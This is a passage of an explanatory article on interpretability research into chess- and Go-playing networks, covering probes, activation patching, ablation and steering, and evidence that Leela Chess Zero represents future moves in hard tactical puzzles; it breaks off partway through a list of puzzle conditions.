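# Intervening on Look-Ahead and Concept Representations in Chess- and Go-Playing Networks

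## What does it mean to intervene inside a game-playing network?

A neural network that plays chess or Go passes a board position through a stack of layers and gives each legal move a probability. Each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which anyone with a copy of the network can record or overwrite. Researchers have found information in the activations about concepts such as king safety and about moves that would come later in the game. Some have also intervened in the network, which means they changed activations partway through the computation, to see whether it then chose a different move.

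Board games are convenient for this work because the networks are strong, other engines can check which move is best, and players have spent centuries naming the ideas that a network might contain. It is still unclear whether a person who has located a plan or a concept inside a network can use it to direct play, or only to explain play after the fact.

### The network and the search around it

Most of the networks in question follow AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it a single network with two outputs:

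(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position. The policy p is a vector with a probability for each move. The value v is a number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Researchers call the network a policy network when they use only p.

AlphaZero chooses moves using a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs outside the network, rather than simply playing the move with the highest p. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, at each step favouring moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. After many simulations (800 per move during training), the engine chooses a move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

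The search also supplies the training target. If z is the actual result of a game and π the distribution over moves that the search arrived at, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value toward the game's actual result, the second pulls the policy toward the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. So the network learns to produce in a single pass roughly what the search found with hundreds of evaluations. Training toward that target favours any internal computation that anticipates the search, which is one reason to suspect that such a network might itself look ahead.

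Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for chess. With search, it is among the strongest chess engines, but researchers usually turn the search off. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this to study algorithms that emerge within the network. The search looks ahead by design, so a good move made with it reveals little about what the network computed. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, also left out the search, because they wanted to study the "intuitive" side of the program's play. Removing the search also makes the effect of an edit easier to measure, because a single pass through the network has one output. The same edit inside a search would change hundreds of evaluations, and the search might correct or magnify the damage.

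The price is that the experiments concern a weaker player than the full engine. Chess measures strength in Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives an expected score (a draw counts as half a win):

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts human ratings between about 500 for weak players and about 3000 for the strongest, though ratings vary between pools of players. Jenner and colleagues mention a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only Leela's policy and passed 2600, which is below the best humans and far above most amateurs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists AlphaZero's policy network at 1620, but that rating comes from a different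 pool, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the gap in strength.

### Leela's transformer

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a separate vector of numbers for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square's vector initially encodes the piece on it, general information such as castling rights, and a fixed list of the squares a piece could reach from there in one move. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

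Each square is then represented by a vector of 768 numbers, which passes through 15 layers. Apart from a normalising step, each layer only adds an update to the vector, so information from an early layer can persist until a later layer uses it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. To find how much square i should take from square j, the head compares a "query" vector from i with a "key" vector from j. It then adds a term that Leela's developers call smolgen, which a small network computes from the whole board. Finally, it scales the results so that the weights for each receiving square sum to one. Square i receives a mixture of information from the other squares, combined according to these weights.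 The network's 360 heads compute about 1.5 million attention weights for a single position, and a researcher can set any of them to zero.

At the end, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into moves. It computes a source vector and a target vector for each square. The raw score, or logit, of a move is the product of the source vector where the piece starts and the target vector where it lands:

logit(a → b) = source(a) · target(b)

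The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The logit of a knight move from e5 to g6 depends only on the final vectors at e5 and g6. Information from elsewhere on the board can affect that logit only by first reaching one of those two squares. This makes Leela convenient to study, because a researcher can examine what information the network stores at a particular square and how it got there.

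Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, so editing a position would also require inventing a plausible history for it. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues first retrained the network slightly to use only the current board, and found it as strong as before.

Newer Leela networks treat each square as a token and score moves by their source and target squares. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3, the latest in a family of networks that predict the move a human of a given rating would play. In these networks, "the chosen result" of an intervention may be a more human move rather than a better one.

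### Convolutional networks

AlphaZero's own network works differently. McGrath and colleagues describe 20 blocks, each with two convolutional layers and an output of 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 for the board. A convolution updates each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same filter everywhere. Information on a1 therefore needs seven convolutions to reach h8. On a 19×19 Go board, crossing from corner to opposite corner takes eighteen.

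Silver and colleagues thought convolutional networks suited Go better than chess. The rules of Go are the same at every point of the board and depend on whether neighbouring points are empty. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can cross the board in one move. A transformer's attention links any two squares within one layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the project's BT4 transformer has fewer parameters than its strongest convolutional network, but a policy 270 Elo stronger.

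Go programs stayed with convolution for longer. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among the superhuman programs built on it. KataGo, which is open source, first supported transformers in an official release on 29 July 2026, and its developers described them as stronger than all its earlier models. Transformers are attractive partly because Go has long-range structures such as the ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that interleaving transformer blocks with convolutional ones raised the win rate in 19×19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9%.

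A convolutional network has a vector at each square but no attention weights, so an intervention can't cut the link between two distant squares by changing a single number. McGrath and colleagues therefore read each AlphaZero layer as a whole, all 16,384 numbers at once.

### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a network's recorded activations without changing the network. McGrath and colleagues treated a chess concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One such function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another is the king-safety score that the engine Stockfish computes. For each layer, with activation vector z, they fitted weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b came close to the concept's value. They then scored the fit on positions they had not used for fitting. No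 layer can contain more information about the board than the input, so a probe that does better on a layer than on the raw input shows that the network has put the information into a more accessible form.

Activation patching replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another. In the chess version, a researcher takes a "clean" position and makes a "corrupted" copy, perhaps by removing a pawn, so that the clean position's best move is no longer good. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted copy and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean position, replacing the activations at one layer and one square with the saved ones. If the best move loses probability, the original activations carried something necessary. Pasting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the move. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How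 to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero and sometimes by substituting its average over many inputs. The component can be an entire attention head or one attention weight between two squares. Ablation is less precise than patching, which changes only what differs between two positions. It removes all the information the component carried, and zero is not an especially natural value for the component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations.

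The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space that can serve as a concept vector. Another common method, which uses no probe, takes the mean activation over positions that show the concept and subtracts the mean over positions that do not. The two methods can give different directions, even for the same concept and layer.

Steering adds such a direction to the activations while the network runs, replacing z with z + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the standard use in language models, where the aim is to shift behaviour systematically. The strength can also come from a probe. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a study of a robot-control network, wanted to move a probe's reading from ζ to ζ′ and so added

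(ζ′ − ζ) w / ‖w‖²

Taking the product with w gives exactly ζ′ − ζ, so arithmetic guarantees the new reading. Whether the network's behaviour follows is the experiment.

Concept vectors start from an idea that a person already has, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations. It is a second, smaller model that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Researchers look at the positions where a feature is most active and name it if they can see a pattern. Monroe and colleagues trained a closely related model, a cross-layer transcoder, on Maia-3 and found features for forks and pins. However, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that neither accurate reconstruction nor a clear interpretation guarantees that a feature has any causal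 use.

The logit lens feeds the residual stream from an intermediate layer into the output head, skipping the layers between. For a chess network, the result is the move it would play if it stopped at that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows how the network's ranking of moves changes, much as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) follows the probability of a word through the layers of a language model. The method assumes that the output head produces meaningful output from an intermediate vector. This is plausible when every layer adds to the same stream, but less so in the early layers. Leela also normalises the stream itself, which Jenner and colleagues say makes certain interpretability techniques harder to apply; the logit lens is probably one of them.

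### Measuring the effect in log odds

Most of the chess experiments express the effect of an intervention as a fall in log odds. If a move has probability p, its log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm. At 50% the odds are even and the log odds are 0. Jenner and colleagues report an average reduction of 1.88 for one of their interventions. Starting from 50%, that gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13

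or about 13%. The same reduction has quite different effects on probability elsewhere on the scale.

| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after a fall of 1.88 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.72 | 94% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.88 | 13% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −4.08 | 1.7% |

Log odds are a sensible unit because the output head uses a softmax, which makes a move's log odds equal to its logit minus a term that depends only on the other moves. Adding 2 to the logit therefore always adds 2 to the log odds. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, the same addition might raise the move's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

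An average reduction in log odds shows that an intervention made the right move less likely, but not how often the network played another move, or which one. This matters when the goal is to direct play. If the right move's probability falls from 99% to 94%, the network still plays it. At 13%, the network probably plays another move, but that depends on how the other 87% is spread.

### Readable, used, steerable

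Claims about what a network represents come in three strengths, which a chess position from Jenner and colleagues illustrates. White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the 3rd, counting each player's turn as one move.

The information is *readable* if a probe can recover the rook's future landing square, h4, from the activations before anyone has moved. It is *causally used* if damaging it changes the output, for instance by making the knight move less likely. It is *steerable* if an edit chosen in advance moves play toward a chosen result on new positions. The edit must do this more than a random edit of equal size does, and with little damage elsewhere. In this position, that might mean editing the activations to represent a different follow-up and getting the network to choose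 the first move of that plan.

Each condition in the definition of steering rules out a result that could be mistaken for steering. Researchers must compare the edit with a random one of equal size, because any large enough edit will change some moves. They must choose the edit in advance and test it on new positions, because someone who tries a thousand edits on one position will find one that produces the desired move. The network must also still play competently elsewhere, because a network that makes the chosen move but blunders everywhere else is broken.

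A network may not use the information a probe can read from it. The whole position is in the input, and a probe can pick up traces that later layers don't use. McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure correlation and not causation "in any forms". *Representation Without Control* (2026) gives the same warning about language models, where a readable variable may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output. A probe may also measure something other than what its label suggests. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one to estimate how far a robot had got with its task. It was very accurate (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but its output barely moved when they changed which object the instruction named. They call this weak decodability, and use strong decodability for a probe that responds correctly to such changes. A chess probe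 for king safety could fail in the same way if it had instead learned to detect whether the queens were still on the board.

Steering the robot signal also failed. The researchers shifted the progress reading forward at layer 0, the first layer they probed, but the shift had disappeared from the readings by the next layer, and the robot's actions did not become more like later ones. They conclude that progress is not steerable. That may be too broad, since the probe whose reading did change with the instruction was at layer 10. They also treat steering as the test of whether a network uses a signal at all, but whether a signal can be steered and whether the network uses it are better treated as separate questions.

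A network can use information that is still hard to steer with, because breaking a computation is much easier than redirecting it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that responds only when A and B are both active. Damaging A is enough to stop C from responding, but activating A without B has no effect on C. The knight sacrifice likewise depends on two facts, that the rook can mate on h4 and that Black has to capture. Erasing the first fact might well spoil the move, but writing it into a position without the forced capture should not produce a sacrifice. Patching also has an advantage over steering because it borrows activations from a specific second position that the researcher picked for the purpose, while a steering direction has to work on positions nobody has looked at yet.

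Few studies measure this gap, and the nearest measurement comes from models that write code. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) extracted circuits, or sets of components, linked to the syntax of different programming languages and transplanted their activations into Python prompts. The transplant switched the model's preference to the other language in 2 of 45 settings. Adding a steering direction changed the most likely next token in 9 of the 45, but 6 of those 9 required at least double strength. This is an imperfect example of information that is used but not steerable, because only 6 of 15 circuits counted as specific to their language, even with the larger of two search budgets. Still, the success rates are low for components that a causal search had identified.

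The levels are also not strictly ordered. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse case in language models, where adding a vector changed the output even though researchers could not read the corresponding answer from the activations with the logit lens. A failed reading may only mean that the researcher used the wrong method.

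## Where does Leela Chess Zero hold its future moves?

Jenner and colleagues began this line of work by guessing that Leela might keep information about later moves on the squares of those moves, because the network scores a move from the final vectors on its source and target squares.

In the running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. If the guess is right, the vector on h4 holds something about the rook move before White moves the knight, and Leela's choice of the knight move depends on it. Damaging that vector should then lower the knight move's logit, even though the knight move neither starts nor ends on h4.

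### Finding puzzles that need look-ahead

Most chess positions are poorly suited to testing look-ahead, because strong human players handle many of them without calculating and a network might do the same. The study therefore began with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, which software had extracted from human games. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Each also comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, and the study used only puzzles whose line is at least three moves long.

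In a blog post about the project, Jenner recalls that early results were noisy and the effects often small, probably because many of these puzzles were easy enough to solve by pattern matching. The researchers therefore filtered the puzzles using a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. They discarded every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the solver has to find. Lichess's difficulty ratings were an alternative, but they reflect what is hard for people. Jenner says that studying Leela on the remaining puzzles amounts to studying how it outperforms the smaller network.

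The puzzle set also excludes puzzles where Leela gives less than 50% probability to any of the solver's moves, so Leela solves every puzzle that remains. The methods depend on this because they look for traces of one known continuation, and when Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines. The set also excludes puzzles where Little Demon 2 gives less than 50% probability to the opponent's reply, because without an obvious reply, the 3rd move can't be known in advance.

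About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, passed the filter. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results. The filter changed the mix of positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. Sacrifices often follow this pattern, and a weak network seems to miss them.

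### Making the corrupted boards

Activation patching needs a second position for each puzzle, and the choice of that position decides what the method can find. If the two boards differ in many ways, most of the activations differ too, and swapping almost any of them does damage. When the team took the second position at random from the dataset, many parts of the network looked important and the results localised very little. They wanted a small change that spoils the winning move for a reason that a shallow judgement would overlook. Little Demon 2 made it possible to find such changes automatically:

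1. Generate a few hundred candidates by adding one pawn, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. Throw out illegal positions.
2. Keep the candidates in which Leela gives the old best move less than 10%.
3. Discard those in which Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. This is a strict limit: starting from 10%, it allows a drop to about 8.3%.
4. Discard those in which Leela's value output (its probability of a win minus that of a loss) rises by more than 0.1. In these positions another move has usually become very good, for instance because the opponent's queen now stands where White can take it.
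5. From the rest, take the candidate that changes Little Demon 2's probabilities over all moves the least.

In the example, the corrupted board differs from the original at h6. That square lies between the rook's landing square and the black king, so anything on it blocks the mate. Leela's probability for the knight sacrifice drops sharply, while Little Demon 2's hardly changes.

The procedure singles out whatever Leela detects and Little Demon 2 does not. Look-ahead is a likely candidate, but Leela, as the larger network, could also have learned finer patterns.

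### Patching one square at a time

The researchers then copied the activations for one square after one layer at a time from the corrupted board into the original, and recorded how far the log odds of the correct move fell. With 64 squares and 15 layers, this took 960 separate edits per puzzle.

In the example, the square where an edit does the most damage changes with depth. In the early layers it is h6, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers it is h4, which the architecture gives no reason to expect. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands. Averages over the whole dataset show the same pattern.

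The effect is clearest at layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14). Patching the 3rd move's target square at that layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the two target squares and the corrupted square averaged 0.55 across puzzles.

This comparison is a stricter test of the hypothesis than it may seem. The 0.55 comes from picking the most damaging of about 61 squares in each puzzle after seeing the results, whereas the puzzle's solution fixes the 3rd-move target square in advance. If h4 mattered only because it is in a busy part of the board, other busy squares should often have matched its effect.

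The effect varies widely between puzzles, though. The paper reports an average of 1.88 ± 0.04, where the margin is two standard errors. With 22,500 puzzles, that implies a standard deviation of about 3, well above the average. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that the effects are usually large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. The team looked at some of those by hand and could explain many of them away, though Jenner granted that this might not convince readers.

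An appendix to the paper repeats the measurements on Leela's value head, using the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. The pattern is much the same. This is unsurprising because the two heads share the body of the network, but it shows that the information on the 3rd-move square also affects Leela's estimate of who is winning.

### The head that links the two squares

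Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn to find what carries the information from h4 to the knight's squares. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

The head's attention weights suggest that it moves information from the 3rd-move target square to the 1st-move target square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights is on this link, which in the example runs from h4 to g6. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

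A large attention weight shows that a square receives information, but not that the information affects the network's output. So they set only this weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights and all the other heads as they were. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

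That result is striking for a change to a single number, and it agrees with the patching results, where the 3rd-move square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st-move square matters most after layer 12. But in most of the puzzles, the drop from cutting the link was less than 1.5. L12H12 is probably one of several routes, and the paper allows that other heads may play a similar role.

### Piece-movement heads

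If L12H12 moves an evaluation of the rook move to the g6 square, other parts of the network must have computed that the rook move is good. Jenner and colleagues looked for these parts among heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square mostly attends to the squares a knight's move away. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They found weaker signs of heads for the other pieces and left those heads out. Different heads seem to handle a pawn's ordinary moves and its captures, and the network probably handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

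Such heads could help the network work out what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached. For example, a rook head connects h4 with the rest of the h-file and the fourth rank even when no rook stands on h4. If the network represents h4 as the rook's destination, the rook heads could pass that information to the squares the rook would then attack.

To test the idea, the researchers blocked information from leaving the 3rd-move target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move. In the example, this means setting to zero every weight that carries information from h4 to another square in any rook head. They spared the link to d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still consider the move itself but not its consequences. They ran the test on puzzles whose principal variation continues past the 3rd move, since those have further consequences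 to work out. This excludes the example, whose line ends with mate on h4 at the 3rd move.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. As a control, cutting the flow of information in the heads for the other piece types had little effect, as did cutting it at a random square. The damage is therefore unlikely to have come from the heads or the square being fragile in general.

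This effect is far more common than the one from L12H12, but it also comes from a far larger edit. When the piece is a rook, the test removes about 1,800 weights at once, 63 in each of 29 rook heads. These heads presumably also carry more ordinary information, such as which squares a rook currently attacks or defends. Cutting h4 out of them blocks information about what is on h4 now, as well as anything the network has computed about what will be there later. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Leela relies on information spreading from the 3rd-move square along that piece's lines of movement, but less direct evidence that the information concerns the consequences of a future move.

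### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the 3rd-move square matters, but not what its vector contains. For that, the researchers trained a probe to predict the 3rd move from Leela's activations. They modelled it on the query-key product inside L12H12. If t₁ is the target square of the 1st move and t₃ that of the 3rd, the probe gives each square y the probability

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

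h_y is the 768-number vector on candidate square y after a chosen layer, and h_t₁ is the vector on the 1st move's target square. The probe learns the matrices U and V and the bias c. U compresses h_y to 32 numbers, V does the same for h_t₁, and the score is the dot product of the two shorter vectors. This product is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. In the example, a good probe scores the pairing of h4 with g6 highest.

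A second probe of the same form predicts the square s₃ from which the piece sets out:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_t₃ + c′ )

The researchers gave the second probe the true value of t₃ during training and the first probe's predicted square at test time. They used 70% of the puzzles for training and the rest for testing, and trained a separate probe for each layer.

The probe's accuracy in predicting the target square mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, reached 15%. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can learn a little from the board information that passes through random weights, but most of its accuracy depends on Leela's training.

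The random network is a fairly weak baseline, however. It rules out the possibility that the probe works out the move by itself, but the probe could still be reading facts about the present board that any trained chess network might compute, such as the squares from which a rook could give check. In a set of forcing puzzles, such facts could narrow down the 3rd move considerably. Probing a trained but weaker network would have been a stricter test. Jenner told AXRP that the probe alone would be suggestive but difficult to interpret. The interventions, by contrast, are causal but less obviously about look-ahead, so the case for look-ahead depends on both kinds of evidence pointing to the same square.

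The probe result holds up in a replication. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same filters, obtained 23,601 solved puzzles and reached 90%. They also found similar patterns in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used the original Leela network, which takes previous board positions as input, so Jenner and colleagues probably did not create the effect by retraining Leela to do without those positions.

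### Where the effects weaken

All the figures so far come from hard puzzles that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In the comments under the blog post, Jenner says the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, but this is an impression, not a measurement. Much of Leela's playing strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game, and the experiments hardly cover such positions. In the podcast, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always goes on, but that simple heuristics are often enough to choose the move, which makes the look-ahead redundant.

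Even among the hard puzzles, the results depend heavily on sacrifices. An appendix splits the dataset by whether the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, as they do when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles, though most of the experiments show a similar, weaker pattern in the others. The exception is L12H12. When the squares differ, cutting the single link from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square does less damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights, so the head may have a different function in those puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the same puzzles more finely and also found the head most important when the first two moves share a square and the 3rd goes elsewhere.

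This matters more than it appears from the 83%. Before filtering, the two squares differed in 53% of the puzzles. The best evidence about L12H12 therefore comes from a type of position that is a minority even among Lichess puzzles, which are more tactical than ordinary play.

The overlap also creates an ambiguity, because information arriving at g6, where both the knight and the pawn land, could concern White's move or Black's reply. To separate the two, the researchers took puzzles in which the squares differ and cut the link in L12H12 from the 3rd-move square to the 2nd-move square. This had even less effect than cutting the link to the 1st-move square, so the destination that matters seems to be the square of White's first move.

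Patching the 2nd-move square has little effect when it differs from the 1st-move square. This is surprising if the network looks ahead, because the sacrifice works only because Black has to capture, and one would expect the capture to be important in the calculation. The paper offers two possible explanations. The filter admitted only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may have little to work out. Or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the 1st move look any worse, in which case its log odds would not fall.

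The lack of effect could also be due to the method, since patching detects only information that differs between the two boards. If Black would answer the sacrifice in the same way on the corrupted board, the patch replaces the information about the reply with a near copy of itself and has little or no effect. Cruz also found no significant direct effect for the 2nd move, but could read its target square from the activations with a probe. So the information seems to be present, but it remains unclear whether Leela uses it.

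The experiments also follow a single line of play. The paper does not test whether Leela compares alternative lines, which would be closer to search, or whether it looks beyond the third move. Later work studied both questions.

### Removing a move without replacing it

Every intervention in the study removes support for the correct move. The patches overwrite information that supports the move with information from a board where it fails, and the ablations cut links that the move depends on. The paper does not report how often Leela then chose a different move, or which one.

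The researchers also patched in only one direction, from the corrupted board into the original. The reverse experiment would test sufficiency by pasting the h4 vector from the original board into a run on the corrupted one. If Leela then sacrificed the knight despite the blocked mate, the researchers would have made the network play a move they chose. This control would still be limited, because it requires a twin position in which the plan works.

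None of the paper's appendices contains a test that inserts a different future move. They cover the architecture, Leela's playing strength, the value head, the construction of the puzzles and corrupted boards, the training of the probes, the error margins, the split by target squares and the software. Their additional experiments all use the same patches, ablations and probes as the main text.

The probe would seem to offer a way to write a move in, but unlike a linear probe it supplies no fixed direction to add. Making some other square y look like the 3rd-move target instead of t₃ would mean adding to the vector on the 1st-move square a multiple of

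Vᵀ U (h_y − h_t₃)

This direction depends on the current position's vectors on y and t₃, so the experimenter would have to recompute it for every board. Even then, the edit might change only the probe's output, or it might only make the original move less likely, as the ablations do. A convincing test would need positions where a different first move leads to y, so that Leela has a specific alternative to switch to.

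The team also tried a cruder experiment, subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. Jenner told AXRP that this often harms Leela's play, but that arbitrary changes to the activations do similar harm, so the damage is weak evidence about the future move in particular. Jenner said it would be good to add vectors from the probe and have the model pick another move, but "we don't have any results like that."

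The researchers came closest to finding a more structured effect in an unpublished trial on a few hand-made puzzles with two winning first moves. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves, but dropped when they intervened on both. This was also a removal test, and they never extended it to a large set of puzzles.

Jenner also doubts that Leela contains a retargetable search, meaning a general planning procedure that stores its goal separately, so that an experimenter could overwrite the goal and make the network plan for something else. The team did not look for one. In the blog post, Jenner expects any search inside Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and says it may not explicitly represent the goal of winning. If so, there would be no single setting to change, and anyone who wanted to redirect Leela's play would have to edit its representations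 of particular moves or concepts.

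## How far ahead does the network look, and is it really calculating?

Jenner and colleagues studied the 3rd move of a single line of play. Cruz extended their methods to the 5th and 7th moves, and to puzzles in which Leela's output is split between two lines. The 7th move is the player's fourth turn, so a person solving a puzzle of that length would have to calculate a fairly long combination.

### Sorting puzzles by target square

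The effects in the earlier study were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for one move's target square, and the squares are numbered in order of first use. In the running example, the knight lands on g6 (square 1), the pawn captures it there (square 1) and the rook lands on h4 (square 2), so the puzzle is a 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123. The label starts with M if the line contains checkmate and N if it doesn't, so the example's full label is M112.

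Longer lines get longer labels, such as 11223. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures the first piece where it landed, the player moves to a second square, the opponent captures there, and the player makes the fifth move of the line to a third square. This is often a double sacrifice. The labels leave out the squares where pieces start because Cruz found that patching those squares had no significant effect in puzzles labelled 112.

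### The 5th and 7th moves

Patching the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most of the 5-move sets. Three sets that start with the same capture show that the size of the effect depends on how the last three moves relate to each other.

| Set | What happens on moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the 5th-move square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the 3rd move, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
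| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that made the 4th move | Weak |

Cruz found the same order among the 3-move puzzles, where the 3rd-move square matters most in type 112, less in type 123 and least in type 122. This suggests Leela handles the 3rd and 5th moves with similar mechanisms. The weak cases may need less preparation, since the player's last move only captures a piece that has arrived on the square.

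The evidence for the 7th move is much weaker. Long puzzles are rare, and Cruz found only about 2,200 even after loosening the filter. The looser filter allowed the weaker network to give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and it ignored that network's prediction of the opponent's reply. More of these puzzles may therefore be solvable by simple heuristics. Patching the 7th-move square had a small effect that varied between puzzle sets. In the set 1123456, a probe's accuracy fell with each more distant move, and for the 7th it was only slightly higher than the same probe's accuracy on a randomly initialised network.

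Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and that the 7th move is probably near its limit. The 5th move seems well supported by the evidence, but the evidence for the 7th is marginal. Patching might understate how far ahead Leela looks, because the corrupted board spoils the first move, and the reason involves the 7th move in only some puzzles.

As with the opponent's 2nd move, a probe could read the 4th, but patching its square had no significant direct effect when no other move shared that square. In 12345 puzzles, the 4th move was harder to read than the player's 5th. This would be odd if Leela worked through a line one move at a time. But a strong threat often works against several replies, so the network could have settled on the 5th move without settling on the 4th.

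### Different heads for mates and other lines

L12H12, the head that links the 3rd move to the 1st, also links moves in longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th-move square to the squares of both the 1st and the 3rd move. In 11233 puzzles, where the pattern of a capture followed by a move elsewhere occurs only at the start, it mostly links the 3rd move to the 1st. The head therefore seems to respond to this pattern wherever it occurs in the line. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the pattern comes at moves 3 to 5 but the head still links the 3rd move to the 1st.

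Outside its preferred pattern, L12H12 matters much less. Patching its output lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average in the 112 set, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. This is the largest effect of any head in any of the 3-move sets. In the 122 and 123 sets, no single head has a strong effect.

A second head in the same layer, L12H17, also carries information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st, but mainly in longer puzzles. In 11231 puzzles, where the 5th move returns to the square of the first, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. Cutting the link in L12H12 does more damage when the line leads to mate, while cutting it in L12H17 does more damage when it doesn't. An experimenter who wanted to edit "the next move in the plan" would therefore need to know the kind of plan in advance, including whether it leads to mate.

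### Two good first moves

All these experiments follow one line of moves, so they can't show whether Leela compares alternatives. In the AXRP interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Daniel Filan described a test that could. Suppose a player can mate with either a knight or a rook, and the network chooses the knight. The test is whether it switches to the rook when an intervention removes the knight mate from its calculations. In response, Jenner could cite only the informal trial on a few hand-made puzzles.

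Cruz carried out a systematic version, without the mates. Each puzzle had to meet a long list of conditions:

- Leela gives each of two first moves at least 30%, and one of them is the correct move.
- After either first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up.
- The winning line is three moves long and does not end in mate, because Leela seems to treat mates differently.
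- The two first moves and the two 3rd moves land on four different squares, so that patching can tell them apart.
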